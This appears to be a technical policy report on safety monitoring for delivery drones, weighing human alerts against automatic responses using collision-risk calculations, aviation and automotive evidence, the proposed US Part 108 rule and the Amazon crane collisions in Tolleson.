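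They concluded that strategic deconfliction and CMSA together handle such mixed traffic more safely than deconfliction alone. De Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, whose team shares members with theirs, later noted that this simulation did not represent the variety of missions that drones fly. The benefit may therefore be larger or smaller in a real city.

Xue and colleagues (2025) use equations to calculate how often flights may go off-nominal before strategic deconfliction alone misses the target. Under the ASTM standard, off-nominal means Nonconforming or Contingent, but in this calculation it has to mean a serious failure, because a drone that only just meets the 95 percent rule may leave its volume briefly on most flights.

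The calculation assumes that two drones cannot collide while all their volumes are valid. A flight that goes off-nominal makes its current and later volumes invalid. If one flight in x goes off-nominal, Xue and colleagues put the chance that a flight has an invalid volume at 1/(2x). With m flights an hour, they calculate the chance that deconfliction works as

(1 − 1/(2x))^(m(m − 1))

They multiply the chance that strategic deconfliction does not work by the collision probability without it, and compare the result with the target. The next table applies their equation to the three traffic densities they considered. Each entry is the highest rate of off-nominal flights at which strategic deconfliction alone still meets the target.

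| Collision probability without deconfliction | 10 flights an hour | 50 flights an hour | 100 flights an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (lighter traffic) | 1 in 430 | 1 in 11,600 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 4.9 million |
| 1 in 100 (denser traffic) | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 500 million |

Xue and colleagues conclude that at 50 flights an hour, CMSA is necessary once more than one flight in 100 million goes off-nominal, but that figure fits only the densest traffic in the table. In their main example, the limit is one in 1.2 million. An operator would need about 3.7 million flights without any going off-nominal to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it met even this looser limit.

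#### One stray drone and a whole city

These limits are so strict because, under the equation, every flight in the hour loses its protection as soon as one flight has an invalid volume. But a stray drone near the clinic does not endanger two drones on the other side of town whose volumes are still valid and separate.

Suppose instead that a pair of flights loses its protection only when at least one of them goes off-nominal. If one flight in x does so, on average halfway through, about one pair in x is exposed, so the collision risk is the probability without deconfliction divided by x. In the main example, the limit would be one off-nominal flight in 1,000, however many drones were flying. At 50 flights an hour, that is about 1,225 times looser than the limit from the published equation, which matches the number of pairs that 50 flights can form.

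Traffic still matters in this version because more drones make a collision more likely without deconfliction. In the densest case, the limit would be one flight in 100,000. NASA's general conclusion that denser traffic can tolerate fewer failures is therefore sound, but its thresholds are much too strict for a regulator to use in deciding when to require CMSA.

#### Injuries on the ground

Xue and colleagues also repeat the calculation for people on the ground, who have more to lose from a drone collision than the operators do. They assume that two drones weighing 2 pounds (0.9 kilograms) each collide at a height of 122 metres and that the pieces fall without air resistance, reaching 51 metres per second. In the worst case, the collision produces 72 dangerous fragments, each hitting one square metre. That gives an average of 0.003 injuries per collision in a rural area, 0.06 in a city, and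 72 in a crowd with one person per square metre.

Only flights over the crowd could miss a target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per flight hour, and they would need CMSA once about one flight in a million went off-nominal. Flights elsewhere would meet the target even without deconfliction. Xue and colleagues describe this target as similar to commercial aviation, but the death rate they cite for scheduled airlines is ten times lower, at 0.15 per 100,000 flight hours (1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour). If that rate were the target, flights over cities would also miss it without deconfliction, so the rate of failures would matter there too.

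The calculation counts only injuries that follow a collision between drones. It excludes injuries caused by a drone that loses power and falls on its own, which can be just as severe and which warning nearby drones would not prevent.

### Putting the response time back

Xue and colleagues assume in their 2025 study that alerts work perfectly, so the study provides little evidence about how well they work. In their model, the provider shares the off-nominal volume the moment a flight goes wrong, and a deconfliction service, which they count as part of CMSA, resolves every conflict at the same instant. The collision risk with CMSA is therefore zero, however many flights fail. They present the assumption as a simplification for a first analysis and recommend studying the effect of delays.

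De Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues point out that a separate service has to act on the warning to keep aircraft apart. If that service relies on a person, air traffic controllers' response times give a rough idea of how much of the warning's benefit remains by the time that person acts.

If alerts prevent a share r of the collisions that stray drones would otherwise cause, the highest acceptable share of off-nominal flights is

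target ÷ (collision probability without deconfliction × (1 − r))

This uses the looser version of the calculation, in which only pairs with a stray drone lose their protection. In the main example, the limit is one flight in 1,000 if r is zero, but if r is one, as NASA assumed, there is no limit.

We can estimate r by assuming that a command can stop every stray drone, that the other steps take ten seconds, and that human response times average 18 seconds with a standard deviation of 8.6 seconds, as they did for controllers who had to judge a suggested solution. We also assume that 14 percent of alerts get no response, as with conflict alerts in the European incidents.

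| Time from departure to collision | Distance at 15 m/s | Collisions prevented if every alert gets a response | Collisions prevented if 14% get none | Flights that may go off-nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 300 m | 14% | 12% | 1 in 880 |
| 30 s | 450 m | 68% | 58% | 1 in 420 |
| 45 s | 675 m | 95% | 82% | 1 in 180 |
| 60 s | 900 m | 99% | 85% | 1 in 150 |

The last column takes unanswered alerts into account. With 20 seconds of warning, the alert barely changes how many failures the system can tolerate. With a minute, the system can tolerate nearly seven times as many as with deconfliction alone. More time than that hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the share of alerts that go unanswered. But alerts have to prevent 95 percent of the remaining collisions if deconfliction reduces the risk 48-fold, or 90 percent if it reduces the risk 100-fold, and no row in the table reaches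 either figure once 14 percent of alerts go unanswered.

The 14 percent figure may be too pessimistic, but it is too optimistic to assume that every stray drone obeys commands and that no alert waits while the coordinator handles another. The table shows why these quantities are worth measuring, but it does not forecast results for any operator.

Other aviation studies have included such delays. *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) simulated remotely piloted cargo aircraft among crewed traffic approaching an airport. It varied both the time between a controller's decision and the start of the manoeuvre, and the chance that a message would be lost. In a safety analysis for the FAA's detect-and-avoid standard, Serres tested delays together with interruptions of the command link.

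The next CMSA simulation could inadvertently repeat the assumption that the response is instantaneous. In the design by de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, the simulator pauses when a drone fails, while software detects the departure, creates the off-nominal volumes and reschedules the remaining flights. These steps will take no simulated time unless the researchers add a delay before the simulator resumes.

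In a test over Mountain View, California, the rescheduling software needed 3.5 seconds to fit one added flight into traffic already free of conflicts. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover about 50 metres in that time. The software resolves conflicts by delaying departures, which cannot help a drone already in the air.

### Can an operator rely on the alert?

An operator in light traffic has a good argument for relying on an alert to a person. Deconfliction has removed nearly all the collision risk, most deviations are slow, and a drone that enters a neighbour's volume will probably miss the other aircraft. When wind pushes a drone off course at 1 metre per second, even a 34-second response stops it within 44 metres. A person can also handle problems that the drone's designers did not foresee, and can weigh landing in a field against flying home over houses.

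Experience so far does not contradict this. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA's evaluation of UTM included 17 service providers and operators by January 2026. Wing and Flytrex have a conflict-free record in that evaluation, but it concerns planned flights, so it cannot show how well anyone responds when a drone strays.

The argument against relying on an alert is that it works best for the departures least likely to cause a collision. A drone that drifts slowly often returns to its course on its own, and nearby aircraft have time to detect the drift. The departures most likely to end in a collision are fast or beyond the operator's control, so the coordinator has only a few seconds to act or no useful command to send. Reliably handling a hundred cases of drift is therefore very weak evidence that a person can handle a sudden wrong turn.

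An average success rate can hide whether alerts prevent harm. Suppose 95 percent of deviations from the planned path are slow and the coordinator corrects all of them, while the other 5 percent are too fast to correct. The operator can report a success rate of 95 percent, but if only the fast deviations would have ended in a collision, the alerts have prevented none.

The objection is decisive in dense traffic, where volumes lie close together, and over crowds, where a falling drone is likely to hit someone. It is much weaker over open country with wide gaps between flights. A safety case should therefore state the fastest departure that a person can stop within the available gap, calculated from slow responses instead of average ones. With a gap of 152 metres, a 34-second response and ten seconds for the other steps, the limit is about 3.5 metres per second. Most wind drift is slower than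 that, but a drone cruising at 15 metres per second exceeds the limit if it turns only 14 degrees off course.

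## Automatic responses and what they add to an alert

A drone that responds automatically can stop sooner than one that waits for a coordinator to read a message. Suppose the automatic drone's software takes half a second to detect that it has crossed a boundary at 15 metres per second, and the drone then brakes as hard as those Evans and colleagues simulated. It stops after about 53 metres, compared with 300 metres when a person took 10 seconds to respond. But a false reading can trigger an automatic response as easily as a real departure, and each kind of response creates its own hazard.

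### What each response needs

| Response | Trigger | Action | Needs a position fix? | Needs the radio link? | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course correction | The drone drifts off its path | It steers back or changes speed | Yes | No | A wrong fix makes it steer off its true path |
| Geofence containment | It is about to cross a boundary | It brakes or turns away | Yes | Not if the software is on board | It may stop in the path of a drone behind it |
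| Holding | It loses its link, or its route is blocked | It hovers or circles | Yes, or it drifts with the wind | Only to receive new orders | It uses up battery and may outstay its volume |
| Return or landing | It loses its link, runs low on battery or develops a fault | It flies home or descends | Yes to return; it can land without one but may drift | No | It may cross other flights or land on people or traffic |
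| Flight termination | It loses control or containment fails | It cuts its motors or opens a parachute | Only to choose where to come down | Not if the software is on board | It falls on whatever is below |
| Detect and avoid | Another aircraft comes too close | It climbs, descends or turns | Yes if aircraft share positions; not always with radar or cameras | Only if a pilot makes the decision | It may leave its volume or hit an obstacle |

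Holding gains time only until the volume closes. If the clinic drone loses its link at 10:04 and hovers over its route, the volume there closes at 10:06 and the drone becomes Nonconforming even though it has not moved. A drone that turns back at 10:05 has a similar problem, because the volume above the depot closed at 10:02 and another operator may have filed a flight there since. The company could keep a return volume open throughout the flight, which uses more airspace, or prepare landing sites along the route.

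Cutting the motors is the last resort because it works when navigation and the radio link have both failed. Without air resistance, a drone flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 60 metres would travel another 52 metres forward before it hit the ground. The software therefore has to act at least that far from a boundary for the wreckage to land inside it. A parachute softens the impact but gives the wind more time to move the drone. A drone descending at 5 metres per second takes 12 seconds to fall 60 metres, and a wind of the same speed carries it 60 metres sideways in that time.

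Detect and avoid can steer a drone away from one hazard and into another. *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, describes an example from a test in Pendleton, Oregon. An Amazon delivery drone was hovering over a practice delivery site when an employee flew another drone above it. Amazon's drone detected the other one, descended and struck a cart that the testers had deliberately put there. The drone came to rest, made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The test was designed to be difficult and nobody was hurt, but real delivery sites also have obstacles below the drone, such as garden furniture and parked cars.

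### A simple monitor that can take over

The software that plans a drone's route and avoids obstacles is often too complex for anyone to prove that it will always behave safely. With run-time assurance, this software still controls normal flight, but engineers add a monitor and a backup controller, which are simpler and can be checked far more thoroughly. When the monitor predicts that the drone will soon break a safety limit, it switches control to the backup, which may only be able to stop or land the drone.

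The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. For a drone approaching a boundary head-on, it must do so at a distance of at least

d = v × τ + v² / (2a) + e

where v is the drone's speed towards the boundary, τ the delay before braking starts, a the braking rate and e an allowance for position error. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 2.5 metres per second per second and a 5-metre allowance, the distance is 57.5 metres.

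A corridor with a half-width of 12 metres is far too narrow for that. On the same assumptions, the backup can keep a drone inside such a corridor only if its outward speed is below about 4.8 metres per second, even if the departure begins on the centreline. A drone at cruising speed reaches that outward speed with a turn of about 19 degrees. To guarantee containment after any wrong turn, an operator therefore needs slower drones, stronger brakes or spare airspace outside the corridor.

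NASA's Langley Research Center built a system of this kind called Safeguard, which Evan Dill, Steven Young and Kelly Hayhurst described in 2016. It is a separate unit that works independently of the autopilot and stores the boundaries of permitted and forbidden airspace. As the drone nears a boundary, Safeguard signals for a contingency manoeuvre. If the drone keeps going, Safeguard ends the flight early enough for the drone to come down inside the boundary.

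Separate hardware matters because a fault that disables the autopilot could otherwise disable the monitor too. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018), in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, added a monitor to the German Aerospace Center's research drones, where it had to share a flight computer with the autopilot. Engineers wrote safety conditions in Lola, a specification language that computes results from streams of sensor data, such as the highest valid altitude so far, and issues a notification when a condition is met. Most of the conditions can be checked in a fixed amount of memory, so those checks cannot gradually take memory that the flight controls need.

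Adolf and colleagues used the monitor to analyse flight logs and ran it live on a flight computer on a test rig. They explain that such a monitor could enforce limits on altitude, speed and location and start emergency procedures, but their study was mainly about detecting problems, so it is weaker evidence about taking control. They also observe that failures in flight often come from unforeseen events that invalidate the designers' assumptions, rather than from programming errors. A backup controller can fail for the same reason. For example, one that lands the drone wherever it is would be safe only if the ground below is clear.

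### Warnings and automatic braking in cars

Cars provide the best evidence on whether acting automatically prevents more accidents than warning a person. Forward-collision warning tells the driver that the car is closing on something ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of police-reported crashes in 22 US states between 2010 and 2014. For most models, she compared cars with an optional system to cars of the same model without it, counting crashes per insured vehicle year and adjusting for other influences on crash risk. One low-speed braking system was standard on two Volvo models, so she compared those with similar cars from other makers.

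| System | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Low-speed automatic braking without a warning | 43% fewer | 45% fewer |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% fewer | 56% fewer |

The figures imply that cars with both warnings and braking had about a third fewer of these crashes than cars with warnings alone. A 2022 analysis by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found a larger difference, with reductions of 16 percent for warnings alone and 49 percent for warnings with braking.

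Neither study assigned the systems at random. Buyers who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, which would make every optional system look more effective than it is. The warning-only systems were also fitted to different vehicle models than the braking systems, and may have had poorer sensors or more irritating alarms. But buyers' carefulness alone probably doesn't explain why braking did so much better than warnings in both studies, since people chose the warnings too.

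Cicchino also found that cars with both functions were hit from behind 20 percent more often. Sudden braking may have shifted some of the risk to the car behind. A drone that stops at a geofence could similarly endanger another drone in its corridor, and the other drone may have no sensor that can detect the first.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. Many F-16s already warned their pilots of approaching terrain, but by the Air Force's figures about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Some of these pilots had become disoriented, and others had lost consciousness in a hard turn and could not have responded to an alarm.

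Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and takes control only when the recovery can hardly be delayed any longer. A pilot who is awake will normally have pulled up by then. The designers' first priority was to "do no harm", their second was to avoid interfering with the pilot's mission, and their third was to prevent collisions. The pilot can override the system.

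During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived at over 600 knots. The instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

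There is no control group for that number. Investigators decide from flight recordings that a crash would have followed, and some of the pilots might have recovered on their own. Flying hours, training and missions also changed after 2014, so a fall in accidents would not be due to the system alone. The individual cases are convincing when the pilot was unconscious, but we can learn little from them about an attentive pilot who gets a good warning.

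Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a system that must respond when a drone leaves its corridor. Terrain does not move, the map is accurate, and climbing is nearly always the right response. For a drone outside its corridor, climbing may lead towards crewed aircraft and descending towards people or buildings. The evidence from fighters therefore supports automatic action most strongly where one manoeuvre is almost always safe and nobody could respond in time.

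### When the automatic action is wrong

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS acted on a false sensor reading. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots could disable MCAS, but they had to work out what was happening while struggling to control the aircraft.

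Drones can fail in a similar way because the autopilot, the geofence and the conformance monitor often use the same satellite receiver. Jamming and spoofing have quite different effects on an automatic response, although Autonomy Global's opinion article *Why GPS-Only Solutions Are Not Enough* treats them alike on the ground that both make the receiver unusable. A jammed receiver gives no position, so the drone can detect the failure and land. Spoofing makes the receiver give a plausible but false position, and in correcting for it the drone may leave an empty corridor and enter a neighbour's volume. As with other navigation errors, the monitor needs a second source of position to detect spoofing, such as a ground radar or a camera that recognises landmarks.

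Automatic actions can also be correct for one drone but dangerous for a group. If a satellite navigation outage affects 20 drones and each lands where it is, they come down in 20 places that nobody has checked. An operator who knew that a nearby school was letting out might delay one drone's landing by a minute. That is a good reason to let operators change an automatic response, though it does not mean the drone must wait for permission to start one.

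### The dispute over manual control

The proposed US rule, which the FAA has not yet finalized, would prohibit designs in which the flight coordinator steers with a stick, throttle or joystick, according to the FAA's explanation quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025). The coordinator could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading". If the manufacturer's instructions did not call for a flight coordinator, the operator would not need one, and a conformance alert might then reach nobody assigned to watch that flight.

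Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, objected that these controls would prevent manual flight when satellite navigation fails, DroneXL reports. Another training company, Drone U, wants pilots or supervisors to keep a manual override "in degraded conditions" (*Part 108*). Other commenters argued that the proposal removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground companies that rely on skilled pilots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The software company Aloft told the FAA that most flights beyond visual line of sight today combine automation with human control. If so, part of the safety record built up under waivers is due to those pilots, and regulators cannot simply credit that part to drones that fly without them.

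People who control drones by hand cause accidents too. In a 2004 review of US military drone accidents, Kevin Williams of the FAA found that human factors contributed to 47 percent of accidents with the Hunter, which a pilot landed by watching it and using a hand controller. The figure was 21 percent for the Shadow, which landed automatically. These are shares of each drone's accidents, not accident rates, so the Shadow's figure could be lower partly because its equipment failed more often. But many of the Hunter's accidents happened while the pilot was landing it, the task that was automated on the Shadow.

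Flight coordinators would also have little practice at flying by hand. The proposal requires five hours of experience with the make and model in the previous 12 months. A coordinator who normally presses "return" would have to take the controls for the first time in months, with the drone out of sight and its position unknown.

The objection about satellite navigation is also limited, because a drone without a position fix can still measure its heading with a compass and its height with a pressure sensor. A coordinator could therefore still order it to turn east and descend, provided the manufacturer has kept those commands working without a fix. A joystick would add little unless the coordinator had a camera view or some other way to locate the drone. Without one, a drone holding its heading in a crosswind of 8 metres per second would drift almost half a kilometre in a minute, whichever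 controls the coordinator used.

Critics are right, though, that the rule must not leave a coordinator with commands on screen that no longer work. US rules for crewed light-sport aircraft with simplified controls suggest a reasonable standard. The design must prevent loss of control in likely circumstances regardless of what the pilot does, and the pilot must be able to "quickly and safely discontinue or alter the flight" (CustomsMobile, *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls*). If a drone met both requirements after losing satellite navigation, the coordinator would keep the most important authority, which is to end or change the flight, without steering the drone manually.

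Some operators want separate rules for simpler flights. A proposal published by DroneXL (2025) would allow low-risk flights with a certificated remote pilot who uses ordinary controls or a simple programmed route. This would suit a pilot inspecting a bridge with one camera drone, but not a coordinator with 20 deliveries in the air, who would have to neglect 19 drones to control one manually.

### Two drones and a crane

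On 1 October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's factual record on the first drone, reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025), gives a detailed sequence of events but no cause.

Amazon's ground crew scanned the surrounding rooftops for obstructions at about 6:58 a.m. and found none. The next scan was due around midday. Between 7:30 and 8:00 a crane crew put up a mobile crane about 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) from the drones' base, and by the time of the accident its tip was about 197 feet (60 metres) above the ground. The drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03, when the drone was at about 200 feet and 150 feet west of the crane.

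A conformance monitor would probably not have raised an alert before this collision because, as far as the flight data show, the drone was at its planned height on its planned route. Amazon says the drones worked as intended, according to DroneDJ, which is consistent with the data, but the plan led them into a crane. A geofence would not have helped either, because nobody had added the crane to it.

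The heights also differ slightly. A drone at exactly 200 feet would have passed just above the crane's tip, but the crane operator estimated that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet. The crane operator may have misjudged the height, or the drones may have been lower than their data indicated. If they were lower, a monitor using the drones' own altitude data would have missed a real departure.

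An alert could have prevented the second crash. That drone left the base at 9:56:25, according to its record in NTSB Reports (2025), more than seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped. A monitor that treats missing reports as a departure from the plan would have flagged the first flight within seconds. With NASA's 30-second time-out, the flight would have become Contingent before 9:50. Even a coordinator who took several minutes to respond could have kept the second drone on the ground. The operator's software could also have blocked the launch automatically, if it were set to block launches along any route where a drone has just disappeared.

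At 9:58:04 the second drone began to fall, dropping about 145 feet in four seconds before contact was lost. An alert at that point would have told the coordinator about a crash that had already happened. It is unclear from the investigators' published narrative whether Amazon's staff noticed the loss of the first drone before they launched the second. A monitor could have prevented the second crash if they had no alert about the first, but if they had one and launched anyway, they needed a rule for how to respond.

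Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that Amazon briefly paused its Arizona service and added inspections that look for cranes. More frequent inspections find obstacles sooner, but a crane can go up in half an hour. A sensor on the drone that detects obstacles ahead would address the problem more directly. Pilot Institute cited Tolleson as evidence that detect-and-avoid equipment should always be compulsory, but it also complained that the proposed rules do not address hazards on the ground. The complaint about ground hazards is the relevant one, because equipment that detects only other aircraft would not have stopped either drone from hitting the crane.

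Drones have continued to hit obstacles. On 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. It came down on a neighbour's roof and got tangled in power lines. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reports that federal regulators have opened an investigation. A thin cable is much harder to detect than a crane, and a drone that hits a cable while climbing from a delivery is probably still inside its filed volume.

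### Wait, act, or act unless someone objects

When a monitor detects a departure, an operator can choose among three basic designs. The drone can alert a person and carry on until it receives a command. It can act at once and inform the person afterwards. Or it can announce an action and take it unless the person objects before a deadline, as UN Regulation 157 requires of cars whose drivers fail to take over.

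Alerting the operator and waiting avoids needless manoeuvres but fails if nobody answers. In the earlier estimate for a collision 30 seconds after departure, alerts prevented 58 percent of collisions, leaving 42 percent. An immediate automatic response could prevent nearly all collisions if the drone still obeys its software, but it also turns every false alert into a manoeuvre. With 50 false alerts for each real one, acting at once is safer only if a needless manoeuvre is less than about 1/120 as dangerous as a real departure that nobody corrects (0.42 ÷ 50). If the operator cuts false alerts to five for each real one, the limit rises to about 1/12. The danger of a short hover in empty air should be well below both limits, but that of opening a parachute over a busy street might exceed both.

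A deadline is supposed to combine the advantages of both, but it works only if the person responds quickly. The next table uses the 18-second average response time from the controller experiment, with 14 percent of alerts unanswered. It is based on three assumptions: the alert reaches the person when the drone's software detects the departure, a cancellation takes effect immediately, and anyone who responds in time recognises a false alert.

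| Deadline | Distance beyond the boundary if the drone leaves at 15 m/s | False alerts cancelled in time | Needless manoeuvres per 1,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (act at once) | 53 m | None | 50 |
| 10 s | 203 m | 12% | 44 |
| 20 s | 353 m | 58% | 21 |
| 30 s | 503 m | 78% | 11 |

A 10-second deadline has most of the disadvantages of both designs. The drone travels almost four times as far as it would if it acted at once, and the person cancels only about one in eight needless manoeuvres. With a 30-second deadline, the person has real influence, but a drone that took a wrong turn is half a kilometre away. For fast departures, no deadline in the table gives the person enough time and also keeps the drone within a 152-metre gap.

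The operator can avoid this choice by separating the first action from the final one. The drone stops as soon as its software detects the departure, and the deadline applies only to what it does next, such as landing or returning. Stopping is easy to reverse if the alert was false. If the coordinator takes 34 seconds to answer, the drone uses some battery while it waits but stays about 53 metres from the boundary. If the coordinator does not answer, the drone goes to the nearest prepared landing site that it can reach without crossing another flight.

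This arrangement needs a drone that can hover, a reliable position fix and enough room to stop. A fixed-wing drone circling at 15 metres per second in a 30-degree bank needs a circle about 80 metres across, so it cannot hold inside a corridor 24 metres wide. After a navigation failure, even a drone that can hover will drift while it waits, so the operator should set a much shorter deadline or have it land at once.
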